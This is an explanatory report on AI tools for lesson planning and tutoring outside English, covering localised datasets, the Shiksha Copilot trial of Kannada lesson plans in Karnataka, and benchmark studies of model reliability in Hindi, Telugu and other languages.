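Local examples can come from a model's training data or from details the teacher includes in a request. The makers of Latam-GPT train it on Latin American university theses, digitised books and congressional transcripts, according to EdTech Hub (2026). Teachers in Sierra Leone use a chatbot called TheTeacher.AI through WhatsApp. In a study that Adam and Lester describe, 66% of teachers said they preferred it to web search partly because it created material they couldn't find online, such as stories with local characters and morals. A teacher can supply a village's name and crops more easily than Krio or Mende verb endings, so examples may be the part of localisation that least needs a dataset. Adam and Lester caution that much local detail is not in digital form and that a model's adaptations may be superficial.

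*Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these Indian efforts to put cultural knowledge into training data, is a general-purpose collection of 22,500 instructions with answers and 100,000 preference examples in ten Indian languages. An LLM translated English examples that were taken from 57 existing datasets or generated by a model. People then corrected the language and, where it seemed useful, replaced foreign references with Indian ones.

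Rachamalla and colleagues distinguish three levels of Indian context. At the first, a request for breakfast ideas is answered with pancakes and cereal. At the second, the same request is answered with idli, dosa and poha. At the third, the request specifies Indian breakfasts. The second level is the most useful for a classroom tool, because a teacher working in Kannada shouldn't have to add "for India" to every request.

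Pragyaan was not designed for schools. Its 56 task types include mathematics questions, reading comprehension and seven kinds of Sanskrit greeting, motto and name, but none for lesson plans or for a particular class or syllabus. The instruction set averages only about 2,250 examples per language. Pragyaan may help a model choose a familiar food for a word problem, but not numbers that a Class 4 pupil can handle.

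### Translating a problem and localising it

Suppose an American worksheet has this problem: "Emma buys 3 pounds of apples at $1.25 a pound. She pays with a $5 bill. Find the difference between the amount she pays and the cost." The apples cost $3.75, so the answer is $1.25.

A word-for-word Hindi translation keeps Emma, the pounds and the dollars. It may also introduce an error, because *bil* in Hindi means an invoice, not a banknote, so Emma now seems to owe $5. A localised version might read: "Lakshmi buys 3 kilograms of tomatoes at ₹40 a kilogram. She pays with a ₹200 note." The tomatoes cost ₹120 and the answer is ₹80. This sounds like a real trip to the market, but the problem is easier because it no longer has decimals.

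| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Emma becomes Lakshmi, apples become tomatoes | Familiarity only |
| 3 pounds becomes 3 kilograms | Mostly familiarity, since the pupil still multiplies by 3 |
| 3 pounds becomes 1.36 kilograms, an exact conversion | Much harder multiplication |
| $1.25 and $5 become ₹12.50 and ₹50 | Familiarity only, since the digits are the same |
| $1.25 and $5 become ₹40 and ₹200 | Easier, with no decimals |
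| 3 kilograms becomes 750 grams, still at ₹40 a kilogram | Harder, with an extra conversion |
| "Difference" becomes *antar*, the textbook term | Same difficulty for a pupil who has learned the term |
| "Find the difference" becomes "How much money does she get back?" | No longer tests the term |

Making a problem familiar to students sometimes conflicts with keeping its difficulty the same. A price of ₹12.50 preserves the arithmetic, but Indian shops now seldom charge half-rupees. Converting the currency exactly is worse, because at 94.4 rupees to the dollar, Lakshmi would pay with a ₹472 note, which doesn't exist. The writer has to decide what the problem is meant to teach and preserve that part, so an instruction to "make this Indian" is not enough for a translator or a model.

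The effects in the table are also predictions. An unfamiliar unit may distract some children even when the sum doesn't depend on it, and only a trial with pupils could measure how much. NCERT's *Teaching Tool Languages (MLE) Various GPTs&AI Engines*, a set of training slides, suggests that teachers use Google Translate for textbooks and worksheets, and warns that the results may lack cultural sensitivity. If anyone has altered the numbers, the arithmetic needs checking too.

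### Is missing data the reason the tools struggle?

People who work on classroom AI often say that tools perform poorly in languages other than English because localised datasets are lacking. Some cite Sebastian et al. (2024) for this claim and describe it as a participatory design study with teachers. That study is hard to find, so the claim has to rest on other evidence.

In participatory design, teachers help to shape a tool, usually by trying early versions and discussing what they would change. Such a study can show what teachers need and uncover failures that developers would never have thought to test for, but it is much less useful for finding the causes. A teacher who gets a bad explanation in Kannada cannot tell from it whether the model was trained on too little Kannada, the model lacked the textbook, or the request was vague. The participants are also usually few and keen, so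 their experience may not be typical.

Interviews have the same weakness. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) draws on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 30 teachers who already used AI, ten each from South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. South African teachers said they got no usable output in local languages, and the researchers blamed the training data. That is plausible, given how little text those languages have online, but a lack of general text would explain the problem as well as a lack of teaching data would.

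Comparing a model with and without local data comes closer to testing whether the data improves its answers. When Narang and colleagues stopped their fine-tuned model from looking up NCERT passages, its answers to 700 test questions became 13% less similar in meaning to the reference answers. But the reference answers came from the same textbooks, so a model that could look up passages would tend to match them more closely whether or not its explanations were better. In a survey of 43 users, 86% agreed that the full system's answers were in line with NCERT, but the users had no version without the textbooks for comparison.

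Mantri and colleagues compared their Hindi tutor with Gemma 3 12B, the model they built it from. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers for teaching quality, and the tutor averaged 91.0 out of 100 against Gemma's 80.8. But they also report scores between 83.0 and 83.8 for the tutor at each of its five levels, which can't average 91.0, so the gain could be ten points or only about three. The tutor's answers were hardly any closer in meaning to expert linguists' answers than Gemma's were, so the training seems mainly to have changed how the model explained things.

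Belay and colleagues report that combining their two kinds of training improved the African tutors by 1.8% to 15.5%, as judged by GPT-5.2. The smaller models learned from conversations generated by Gemini, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model, in which case that part would have appeared without the dictionaries.

A better experiment would fine-tune three copies of one model: the first on local teaching data, the second on the same amount of translated teaching data and the third on ordinary text in the same language. Teachers from the state would then rate lessons from each copy without knowing which copy had produced them, and pupils taught from the lessons would take a test. If the first copy beat the second, the data's local origin would matter, not just its language. If the second beat the third, teaching data would be more useful than general text. The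 experiment would need to include a language such as Santali as well as Hindi, because a model that already writes good Hindi may gain from local data in ways that a model that can't yet write basic sentences reliably would not.

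## What happened when an AI tool wrote lesson plans in Kannada?

Educators who checked lesson plans written by the AI tool Shiksha Copilot changed 94.4% of the sections in the Kannada plans, but only 4.1% of those in the English ones. The tool wrote every plan in English and then translated some into Kannada, so the difference mainly shows how badly a small model translated school material into Kannada in 2024–25. Teachers, who saw only the corrected plans, rated most of them highly and reported spending about two hours less a week on planning.

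*Shiksha Copilot*, a paper by researchers at Cornell University and Microsoft Research India, describes the trial. The trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025 and covered 1,043 teachers of Grades 5 to 10 in 757 public schools across Karnataka. All the schools taught in Kannada, and some also had English-medium classes. The Sikshana Foundation, a non-profit that has worked in the state's public schools for over 22 years, trained the teachers and paid for the trial with charitable grants.

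### From textbook to lesson plan

Karnataka's education department requires lesson plans in the "5E" format, named after its five phases: Engage, Explore, Explain, Elaborate and Evaluate. Before the trial, the foundation held discussions with 29 teachers. They needed plans that used this format, followed the state syllabus and worked in schools with little equipment. The tool and its curators produced these plans in six steps:

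1. The developers extracted the text of the science, mathematics, social science and English textbooks and cut it into passages of 512 tokens, which a search program could look up by chapter.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted learning objectives for a lesson, and curators corrected them.
3. GPT-4o wrote the plan in English, one phase at a time, using the objectives and the relevant textbook passages.
4. English-medium curators rated and corrected the plan block by block. A block is a section such as an activity, an explanation or a set of questions.
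5. A version of the Indian model Sarvam 1 translated the corrected plan into Kannada, and Kannada-medium curators corrected the translation.
6. Teachers made their own copies of the finished plan, which they could change before using it.

Of the 23 curators, 15 worked on the English plans and eight on the Kannada ones. Some were experienced teachers and others were training to teach. All had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject they reviewed.

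Sarvam 1 has two billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The developers fine-tuned it with a method called LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and trains only those. They used four kinds of data:

- matching sentences from the English and Kannada textbooks, which GPT-4 helped to pair up
- sentences that an LLM wrote around terms from an educational glossary
- general English–Kannada sentence pairs from IndicTrans2, an Indian translation project, prepared by human annotators
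- lesson plan examples that local teachers prepared.

Except for the general sentence pairs, all of this is localised teaching data of a kind that most Indian languages lack. The translator was therefore better prepared for school Kannada than a general-purpose model of its size would have been.

### What the curators changed

The English plans needed few changes during review. Curators checked 7,744 blocks in 965 plans. They rated 96.13% of the blocks suitable for the classroom, wanted minor adjustments to 3.53%, and rejected 0.34% for technical faults such as unfinished text. They edited 314 blocks, or 4.1%. About 71% of these edits affected only formatting, such as line breaks and punctuation, so curators changed the content of roughly 92 blocks, or 1.2% of the total. Many of those changes corrected multiple-choice questions with wrong or repeated answer options.

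The 4.1% excludes the curators' earlier work on the learning objectives, which needed extensive editing. For a Grade 10 lesson on the reflection of light, GPT-4o wrote three objectives, the first of which was to "understand the concept of reflection of light". The curator replaced them with seven, covering the image in a plane mirror, the difference between concave and convex mirrors, and the uses of each. Curators said that plans written from better objectives needed little further editing. One curator who had reviewed 42 plans thought that the objectives required an expert teacher, but that an ordinary teacher could spot the few remaining problems in a plan.

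That may be too optimistic, because the finished lesson plan on the reflection of light, which the researchers print in full, still contains mistakes. It gives shaving mirrors as a use of magnified *real* images, but the enlarged face in a shaving mirror is a virtual image. One multiple-choice question asks which of four options is not a use of convex mirrors, but two of the options are correct answers: gathering light in a telescope and enlarging the face for shaving. A low edit rate shows only that curators found few errors, and they may have missed others.

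The researchers analysed 26 Kannada lesson plans in three subjects. Curators edited 99.0% of the blocks in mathematics, 97.2% in science and 88.9% in social science. They changed only the formatting in 2.5% of the edited blocks, so they changed the language in about 92% of all Kannada blocks. Each plan had already passed review in English, and curators found the teaching sequence largely sound, so most of the corrections were needed because of the translation.

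### The errors

Long sentences were often ungrammatical, and others followed the English so closely that they sounded unnatural or confusing. A science curator gave the example of "Will you come?". Kannada normally puts the verb last and adds an ending to turn the statement into a question (*nīvu baruttīrā?*), so a word-for-word translation makes little sense.

Other errors were in single words or terms. The table shows some of the corrections.

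| Problem | Translator's wording | Curators' correction |
|---|---|---|
| Not the textbook's term | *svātantrya hōrāṭa* (freedom fight) | *svātantrya saṅgrāma* (freedom struggle) |
| Similar word, wrong meaning | *guṇikānta* | *guṇākāra* (multiplication) |
| Similar word, wrong meaning | *samarūpate* (uniformity) | *samamiti* (symmetry) |
| Not specific enough | *aṇṭugaḷu* (glues) | *aṇṭisuva sāmagrigaḷu* (adhesive materials) |
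| Vague | *vinimaya paddhati* (exchange system) | *vastuvinimaya paddhati* (barter system) |
| Vague | *kālanukramaṇi* (chronology) | *kālarekhē* (timeline) |
| Stray English | *oxygen cakra* (oxygen cycle) | a fully Kannada or transliterated term |

Some of these errors are more serious than others. A pupil who reads *svātantrya hōrāṭa* will still understand that the lesson is about the freedom movement, although the exam paper will probably use the other phrase. *Samarūpate* could do more harm in a lesson on symmetry, because Kannada mathematics books use the related word *samarūpa* for similar figures, such as triangles of the same shape but different sizes. A pupil could therefore connect the lesson with the wrong topic.

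Curators also replaced *kannaḍigaḷu* with *darpaṇagaḷu*, the term for mirrors in optics. The researchers translate the first word as "glasses", but *kannaḍi* is the ordinary Kannada word for a mirror. The translator seems to have used the everyday word where the lesson plan needed the physics textbook term.

Stray English words are easier for a teacher to notice, and many Kannada speakers use words like "mirror" and "glue" in conversation. But the translator was inconsistent. It sometimes left "timeline" in English and sometimes produced a half-translated phrase such as *vinimaya system*, where the textbook has a single fixed term. Curators replaced these words and phrases to match the textbooks.

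Terms that are rare outside school, such as *guṇākāra* and *samamiti*, probably explain why mathematics needed the most correction. The textbook sentences and the glossary were supposed to supply such terms, but the model evidently didn't learn to use them reliably. Splitting Kannada words into many tokens is a less likely cause, since Sarvam 1's tokeniser handles Kannada almost as efficiently as English.

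### From blocks to whole plans

A teacher needs the whole lesson plan to be right. English plans had about eight blocks each on average (7,744 divided by 965). If each block independently had a 4.1% chance of needing an edit, the chance that a whole plan needed no edits would be 0.959 to the eighth power, or about 72%. If only changes to content count, the figure rises to about 91%. For an eight-block Kannada plan, the chance of no edits would be 0.056 to the eighth power, or about one in ten billion.

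The assumption that edits are independent is doubtful. Only one curator reviewed each plan, and the share of blocks that English curators edited ranged from 0% to 16.67%. A strict curator would therefore tend to edit several blocks of the same plan. Errors also repeat, so if the translator uses the wrong word for multiplication in the introduction, it will probably use it again in the activity and the test questions.

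When edits cluster in this way, more plans go unedited. Suppose two curators review the same number of plans, and one edits no blocks while the other edits 16.67%. All of the first curator's plans and about 23% of the second's would go unedited, an average of 62%. If edits were independent and occurred at the combined rate of 8.3%, 50% of plans would go unedited.

Without the assumption, the share of plans that needed no edit must still lie between 67% and 96%. It would be 67% if each of the 314 English edits fell in a different plan, and 96% if the edits were packed as tightly as possible, into about 40 plans. The estimate of 72% is probably too low because edits tend to cluster.

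At least 25 of the 26 Kannada plans must have needed an edit, assuming they were all about the same length. At eight blocks each, the plans had about 208 blocks, and curators left only about 12 unedited. Even if those 12 were concentrated in as few plans as possible, they would fill only one whole plan.

### What the Kannada result measures

The edit rate of 94.4% counts every block a curator changed, whether they replaced one word or rewrote every sentence, so it doesn't mean that 94.4% of the Kannada was wrong. The blocks are also long. The English plan on reflection has about 1,800 words, or more than 200 per block if it has the usual eight blocks. If corrections fell at random, an average of just under three per block would leave only 5.6% of blocks untouched. The curators' accounts of rewritten sentences suggest that many blocks needed more than that, but the study has no measure of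 how much text they changed.

The sample size is less of a concern. With about 208 blocks, the Kannada rate is uncertain by a few percentage points, or somewhat more because blocks from the same plan resemble one another, but this is much smaller than the 90-point gap. However, the 26 plans cover only a fraction of the syllabus, so the differences between subjects could partly reflect which chapters the researchers happened to include.

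Differences between curators can't explain the gap either, though they may have widened it. The strictest English curator edited 16.67% of blocks, less than a fifth of the Kannada rate. The researchers measured differences between curators only for English, where they mattered far more than the subject did. Only one person reviewed each plan, and some Kannada curators may have rewritten acceptable sentences to suit their own taste. A second review of the same blocks would have shown how many of the changes other teachers considered necessary.

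The most important limit is that the figures cover only one translator. They can't show how well GPT-4o would have written the plans directly in Kannada, or how much worse Sarvam 1 would have been without fine-tuning. Much larger models are now available, and Indian developers have released newer ones for schools. India Education Diary's *Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat Launch Four Open AI Models* (2026) describes a September release intended for multilingual teaching tools, along with assistants for pupils and teachers. Plans from a better translator would very likely need fewer corrections, but nobody seems to have repeated the curators' count with a model from late 2026.

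### How teachers rated and used the plans

Teachers rated 81% of the Kannada plans and 87% of the English ones "very good". They thought 18% of the Kannada plans and 11% of the English ones needed some improvement, and rejected about 1% of the Kannada plans and 3% of the English ones. The difference is statistically significant but small.

The 81% reflects teachers' views of the Kannada plans after curators had corrected nearly every block, so it doesn't measure the quality of the model's own Kannada. The ratings show that a translation full of errors can become a plan that teachers like once someone who knows the subject has edited it. The remaining six-point difference could come from errors the curators missed or awkward phrasing they left in, but teachers may also have used the Kannada plans for different subjects and classes.

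Teachers in an earlier pilot judged the unedited output much more favourably. Microsoft's *India's schoolteachers are drafting better lesson plans faster, thanks to a copilot* describes a test in English and Kannada with 30 teachers in 30 schools. The teachers generated their own plans, and 90% said the plans needed minor changes at most. Microsoft does not give separate figures for the two languages, so most of the plans may have been in English. Teachers short of time may also have overlooked wording that a curator would have corrected.

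In the larger trial, teachers created about 5,540 plans from the curated ones, including 1,480 in Kannada. If the 26 plans that the researchers analysed were the only ones available in Kannada, teachers copied each of them an average of 57 times, compared with about four times for each English plan. Teachers clearly wanted more plans in Kannada. When a lesson had no Kannada version, Kannada-medium teachers used the English plan, which they could read, and presumably translated what they needed in class. This would have been harder for a teacher with weaker English.

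Teachers edited only 1.28% of the Kannada plans on the platform, but interviews showed that they didn't necessarily follow the rest word for word. Experienced teachers in particular adapted the plans in their heads, drawing on training materials, colleagues and WhatsApp groups. One English teacher explained that a single lesson can take 10 to 15 class periods, while the plan for the school's records is one page long. The platform therefore recorded very little of what teachers thought was wrong with a plan, and a mistake that one teacher corrected without editing the plan would still be there for the next.

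Some of the tool's Kannada also reached teachers without any curator seeing it. The foundation gave 146 of the more active teachers access to two chatbots and let them generate new plans. About 70 of their questions to the chatbots were in Kannada or asked for Kannada text, for example about the uses of forests. The developers had also tuned the translator on the format of chat replies, so these answers may well have had the same kinds of error as the uncorrected plans. One teacher was pleasantly surprised by how well the tool responded in Kannada, but the researchers did not measure the replies' accuracy.

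### Two hours a week

The estimate of time saved comes from 406 teachers who answered surveys before the trial and three months after it began. On average, they reported spending 2.02 fewer hours a week on lesson planning. More active users reported saving 2.64 hours and less active users 1.50. Teachers' stress over the demands of teaching fell by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale.

With that many teachers, the average saving is unlikely to be due to chance, but individual results varied widely. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.1 hours, about twice the average saving. Some teachers must have reported little change or even an increase. If the results followed a bell curve, roughly three in ten would have saved no time.

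The researchers had no comparison group of teachers without the tool, so other changes during those months could have contributed. The second survey came near the end of the school year, when teachers may have had fewer new lessons to plan. Nearly 200 of the 601 teachers who completed the first survey did not complete the second, and those who found the tool useless may have been more likely to drop out.

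Usage records suggest that the tool didn't account for all of the reported saving. About 61% of users used it on only one day and created an average of 2.62 plans, which for many of them covered a ten-week term. Even if the tool had eliminated the 45 to 90 minutes that each plan used to take, it would have saved them at most four hours over ten weeks, or less than half an hour a week. The less active teachers in the survey, who seem to be mostly these one-day users, reported saving 1.5 hours a week. Spending less time searching for activities could explain part of the difference. Some teachers may also have started using other AI tools, since the share who had never used ChatGPT fell from over 43% to 11% during the trial.

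The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the tool made paperwork faster. Schools must keep lesson plans on record, and many teachers wrote theirs by hand because they had no computer or were not used to typing. With Shiksha Copilot, most produced a plan in the required format in less than 15 minutes, and 87.6% used the tool on a smartphone. Some authorities still required handwritten plans, so teachers there copied out the generated ones. The tool had no effect on other administrative work that also took up teaching time, such as entering pupils' data for a government identity scheme.

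### Who did the extra work

The curators did most of the correcting, and the two hours a week do not account for their time. The researchers do not report how many hours the curators worked, so the net saving cannot be calculated.

If each of the 1,480 Kannada copies saved a teacher 30 minutes, the difference between the fastest old preparation time and the slowest typical new one, the total would be 740 hours, or about 28 hours for each of the 26 plans. Checking a translation probably takes much less than that, so the work would have saved more time than it took, even though nearly every block needed editing.

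Without curators, each teacher would have had to find and correct the errors alone. A teacher who used to write a plan in 45 minutes would save no time if correcting one took an hour, and 57 teachers would repeat the same work. Some would miss errors such as *samarūpate* and teach from the uncorrected plan. Central correction requires a syllabus that many schools share, as Karnataka's schools do. It does not help a teacher who asks a chatbot for material about the children's own village.

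Covering the whole syllabus would take more correction than reaching more teachers. A thousand more teachers could use the same 26 plans with little extra work, but the trial had 965 English plans, and each would need its own review in Kannada. The foundation had eight Kannada-medium curators for this. So few Kannada plans were ready probably in part because there were few curators and a lot to correct, though the researchers don't give a reason.

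During the trial, teachers could change only their own copies of the plans, though many said they wanted to share activities that had worked in their classes. The researchers suggest sharing the work more widely. A correction by one teacher could appear in every later copy, and staff at India's district and local teacher-training centres could help review plans.

### Local examples, difficulty and pictures

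Teachers liked the plans' references to Karnataka. A science lesson used the salty air of the state's coast to explain rusting, and history lessons mentioned places that pupils knew. A social studies teacher said it was hard to remember what each part of the state was known for while writing a plan, and the tool supplied this information.

These examples were local to Karnataka, a state with more than 60 million people. Some teachers said their pupils did not recognise examples from other parts of the state, and others wanted references to the children's own neighbourhoods. A better translator would not have solved this problem, because the developers had designed the retrieval system to produce one plan for the whole state. A few teachers complained instead that the plans neglected the rest of India and the world. Most teachers considered these gaps minor and filled them themselves.

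The mismatch in difficulty was more serious. Plans included material for beginner, intermediate and advanced pupils, but the beginner exercises sometimes required skills that pupils had not yet learned. A Grade 6 mathematics teacher said that even the easiest material needed arithmetic that the class was still learning. Another mathematics teacher said the tool "doesn't know the background of my students". It had the textbook for each grade but no information about the pupils.

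Teachers also found the plans too full of text. A lesson on parallelograms had no drawing of one, and a lesson on photosynthesis had no diagram. The developers had designed the plans to be usable without screens, but teachers still had to search online for visuals. The free videos they found often used language that was too difficult or didn't match the syllabus.

### What pupils learned, and what came next

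The trial did not measure whether pupils learned more, but teachers' own reports were encouraging. They said they used more classroom activities, such as clapping for consonants and tapping their heads for vowels, and that children took part more. Even a good plan needs a teacher with time to use it, and one science and mathematics teacher worked at a school where three teachers handled seven classes.

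The tool has continued to develop since the trial. Sikshana Foundation's *Annual Report 2024-2025* counts 1,095 teachers in the programme in Karnataka, slightly more than in the study. According to the news site FingerLakes1's *Cornell study finds AI lesson planner saved teachers time* (2026), which cites Cornell University's account, the team was testing the system with about 30,000 teachers in neighbouring Telangana in October 2026. No results from that test seem to be available yet. Telangana's main school language is Telugu, so plans in the local language would need a different translator and curators who can correct Telugu.

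## How reliable are explanations, feedback and marking outside English?

Reliability depends on the task as much as on the language. Models from 2024 and early 2025 could match a wrong answer to its likely cause almost as well in Telugu as in English, but most were far worse in Telugu than in English at guiding a pupil to the right answer. On factual school questions, a large model made only slightly more false statements in Hindi than in English but left out more of the key terms. A small model made many more mistakes.

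A teacher who reads Kannada well will notice English word order or missing letters in generated text, but errors in the content can't be seen in the wording. An answer key that gives B when the answer is C looks like any other answer key, and a false explanation of the seasons can be grammatical. To find such errors, the teacher has to work through the problem or know the subject well. Marking errors are especially easy to miss, because the output may be a single grade and the teacher may be using the tool to avoid rereading the pupil's work.

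### Four teaching tasks

*Are Large Language Models for Education Reliable Across Languages?* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four teaching tasks in English, Mandarin, Hindi, Arabic, German, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. The paper's first version, from April 2025, covers six models and the same languages except Mandarin and German. It used 200 tutoring conversations per language and 1,000 items for each of the other tasks.

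To test whether a model could identify a pupil's misconception, the researchers gave it a multiple-choice mathematics question, the pupil's wrong answer and four possible misconceptions. A pupil who says that the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4 is 4, for example, has probably confused factors with multiples. Guessing would score 25%. The researchers chose the three wrong options at random from the rest of the collection, so these could concern unrelated topics such as rounding or expanding brackets. A model could often rule them out by topic alone, which makes the task easier than the one a teacher faces.

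In the feedback task, which used the same questions, the model had to pick the comment written for the pupil's particular mistake. If six pencils cost £1.50 and the pupil says three cost 25p, the right comment points to an error in halving £1.50. Models often picked the comment meant for pupils who answered correctly, which explains that three pencils cost 75p, because they rated it the most informative. That comment is true, and some teachers might prefer it, but it doesn't tell the pupil what went wrong.

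In the tutoring test, the model talked with a weaker LLM that played a pupil. In one problem, the pupil had counted a shop's weekend sales twice. The tutor had the correct answer and was supposed to lead the pupil to it without giving it away. The score averages how often the pupil reached the answer and how often the pupil did so without the tutor revealing it first, using the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower number. With GPT-4o as the tutor in Telugu, the pupil reached the answer in 77.5% of conversations, but the tutor gave it away in 40.5%, which leaves 37% and a score of 50.1%.

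In the marking task, the model graded two translations of an English sentence, each on a scale of 1 to 5. One was a machine translation, and the other was the same translation with one word replaced at random. In Hindi, "It is a kind of tomato" became "Brother is a kind of tomato". The model passed if it gave the damaged version the lower grade. Equal grades counted as a failure, so random grading would pass about 40% of the time.

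The table gives percentage scores from the first version, with the model's instructions in English. The scores for the first three tasks are for English, Hindi and Telugu, in that order, and those for translation grading are for Hindi and Telugu.

| Model | Misconception | Feedback | Tutoring | Translation grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 / 94.5 / 95.2 | 53.4 / 48.7 / 45.2 | 94.7 / 90.5 / 50.1 | 91.5 / 77.2 |
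| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.0 / 89.8 / 86.9 | 51.1 / 43.6 / 43.4 | 93.0 / 72.2 / 58.9 | 77.6 / 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96.2 / 93.2 / 92.2 | 38.2 / 35.6 / 27.6 | 97.0 / 92.7 / 39.5 | 74.1 / 33.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.1 / 91.9 / 89.9 | 17.0 / 13.0 / 10.4 | 22.1 / 24.2 / 27.7 | 92.1 / 81.0 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 / 91.8 / 89.7 | 48.5 / 40.5 / 34.0 | 82.0 / 73.5 / 2.9 | 82.4 / 48.7 |
| Command A | 95.3 / 93.2 / 85.5 | 39.7 / 31.6 / 26.3 | 95.5 / 88.4 / 40.7 | 77.9 / 25.2 |

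Language made little difference to how well the models identified misconceptions. Feedback scores fell more outside English, but they were already poor in English, and improving the models' Telugu would not have fixed that. Even GPT-4o chose the intended comment only about half the time in English.

Tutoring was much worse in Telugu than in English for every model except Claude, which was poor in both because it gave the answer away in 84% of its English conversations. GPT-4o gave the answer away in 2.5% of conversations in English, 8.5% in Hindi and 40.5% in Telugu. The simulated pupil was an LLM too, and its weak Telugu may have made it harder to teach. A child who speaks Telugu at home might have understood the hints better.

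Translation grading is less reliable in Hindi as well. All six models passed at least 96% of the pairs in Arabic, Ukrainian and Czech, but only 74–92% in Hindi and 25–81% in Telugu. A teacher using GPT-4o to mark Telugu translation exercises would have seen a plausible grade each time, even though the model failed to mark down nearly a quarter of the damaged sentences.

In the published version, Gupta and colleagues conclude that at least some models "more or less maintain their levels of performance across all languages". The first version's figures support this for GPT-4o on misconceptions and, more loosely, on feedback, but not on tutoring, where it fell to 50.1% in Telugu and 43.8% in Czech.

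### How much of the gap comes from the language?

Gupta and colleagues machine-translated the questions, misconceptions and comments. They checked some of the translations and found them harder to follow than the English, which could itself lower scores. But every model was tested on the same translated items, so GPT-4o's score of 95.2% on Telugu misconceptions suggests that most of those translations were clear enough.

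Poor translation is also unlikely to explain the difference between Hindi and Telugu on these tasks. An automatic quality measure rated the Hindi questions slightly worse than the Telugu ones, although such ratings are hard to compare across languages. The researchers did not translate the tutoring problems, so the collapse in Telugu tutoring must have another cause. The exception is translation grading, where the undamaged Telugu sentences had by far the lowest quality rating of the six languages, so a model that gave low grades to both the damaged and undamaged versions may sometimes have been right.

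The first version reports averages of 70.9% for English, 63.1% for Hindi and 49.7% for Telugu, which leave out translation grading. These averages also appear to count the misconception and feedback tasks twice, once with English instructions and once with translated ones, because only that calculation reproduces the reported figures. With English instructions alone, the averages would be 72.5%, 67.2% and 52.6%. This narrows Hindi's gap with English from about 8 points to 5, but Telugu's only from about 21 to 20.

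Mistral Large and Command A, neither of which lists Telugu as a supported language, accounted for half of the total drop in Telugu. Excluding them narrows the gap with English on the original averages only from 21 points to 16, so a school could not have solved the problem in 2025 by avoiding those two models.

### Instructions in English, hints in the pupil's language

The models usually performed worse with translated instructions. Across the tasks Gupta and colleagues tested both ways, the average was 71.6% with English instructions and 66.2% with translated ones. GPT-4o's feedback score in Telugu fell from 45.2% to 13.9%, while Gemini's fell only from 43.4% to 37.7%. The main exception was translation grading, where Gemini's score in Telugu rose from 51.9% to 82.1%. The researchers machine-translated the instructions and checked them, but the translations may still have sounded less natural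 than instructions written directly in Telugu.

These results concern the instructions a developer writes and don't mean that pupils should get feedback in English. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) tested hints on primary school word problems across 11 languages and four models, with a stronger LLM as the tutor and a weaker one as the pupil. Hints in the simulated pupil's own language helped, especially in low-resource languages, though real children may respond differently. The two findings are compatible because a developer can write the instructions in English and tell the model to reply in Telugu.

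### Explanations for Nepal's curriculum

Some faults in explanations are unrelated to the language of the reply. Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, took science and mathematics questions for Grades 5 to 10 from Nepal's approved textbooks. People familiar with the curriculum marked each answer pass or fail on seven criteria: following the request, factual correctness, clarity, local relevance, interest, safety and a correct solution. The researchers leave a Nepali-language version to future work, so the marked answers were evidently in English.

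The table gives the percentage of answers that passed on four of the points.

| Model | Facts | Solution | Clarity | Local relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 98.1 | 90.9 | 97.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.0 | 97.5 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 96.1 | 95.1 | 77.5 | 80.1 |

Every model did worst on clarity, though Qwen did almost as badly on local relevance. Models skipped steps, used university vocabulary with young pupils or packed too much into a paragraph. Acharya and colleagues call this the "Expert's Curse". Some answers failed on relevance because they gave prices in US dollars or referred to Western holidays. In Grade 5 mathematics, 39% of Kimi K2's answers failed on relevance.

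GPT-4o's overall score of 97.6% overstates its reliability because it averages seven points, including safety, which every model passed every time. Between about 9% and 17% of GPT-4o's answers had at least one fault. The lower figure assumes that its failures fell on the same answers as often as possible, and the higher figure assumes that they never did. For Kimi K2, the range is 22% to 64%.

Explanations averaged 89.9% over the four models in Grade 5 mathematics, the lowest for any grade and subject, and 96.5% in Grade 9, where the mathematics is harder. Science shows no such trend. The paper doesn't report how many questions each grade had or how often the markers agreed, so small differences between grades may mean little. Still, the result should worry anyone planning to use these tools with younger children, who are also the pupils most likely to be learning in their home language.

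A teacher would notice most of these faults, since a price in dollars is obvious and an explanation full of jargon is nearly as obvious, but a child using the model alone might just give up. No one has tested whether answers in Nepali would be less clear or less accurate.

### Fifty-four factual questions

The most direct comparison of factual errors between languages is small and uses models from 2024. In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025) wrote 54 questions for middle and high school pupils, each with a list of words that a good answer should contain. An answer to "What is photosynthesis?", for example, should mention sunlight, carbon dioxide and glucose. They put the questions to two sizes of Llama 3.1 in 12 languages, including Hindi, Nepali and Tulu, and translated the answers into English with Google Translate.

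Bilingual reviewers then checked answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Farsi, and reviewers also rated the English ones. They counted the expected words and gave each answer an error score of 1 for no incorrect information, 2 for some or 3 for a clearly incorrect answer. The table shows the averages for the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Language | Expected words, 8B (%) | Expected words, 70B (%) | Error score, 8B | Error score, 70B |
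|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4 | 97.5 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Farsi | not given | 87.4 | not given | 1.06 |
| Hindi | 51.2 | 77.3 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Hebrew | 27.3 | 69.3 | 1.93 | 1.44 |

An average of 1.50 means that between a quarter and a half of the small model's Hindi answers contained something false, depending on how many got the worst score. Its English share was 2–4%. The large model's ranges overlap, at 6.5–13% in Hindi and 4.5–9% in English. With only 54 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

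The large model's Hindi answers were much less complete, however, with 77.3% of the expected words against 97.5% in English. Some words may have been lost in translation, or the same idea may have been worded differently. If the omissions were real, they could matter a lot in class. A pupil who learns that plants make food from sunlight and water will lose marks for leaving out carbon dioxide. Because such an explanation contains no false statements, a teacher reading quickly could miss the gap.

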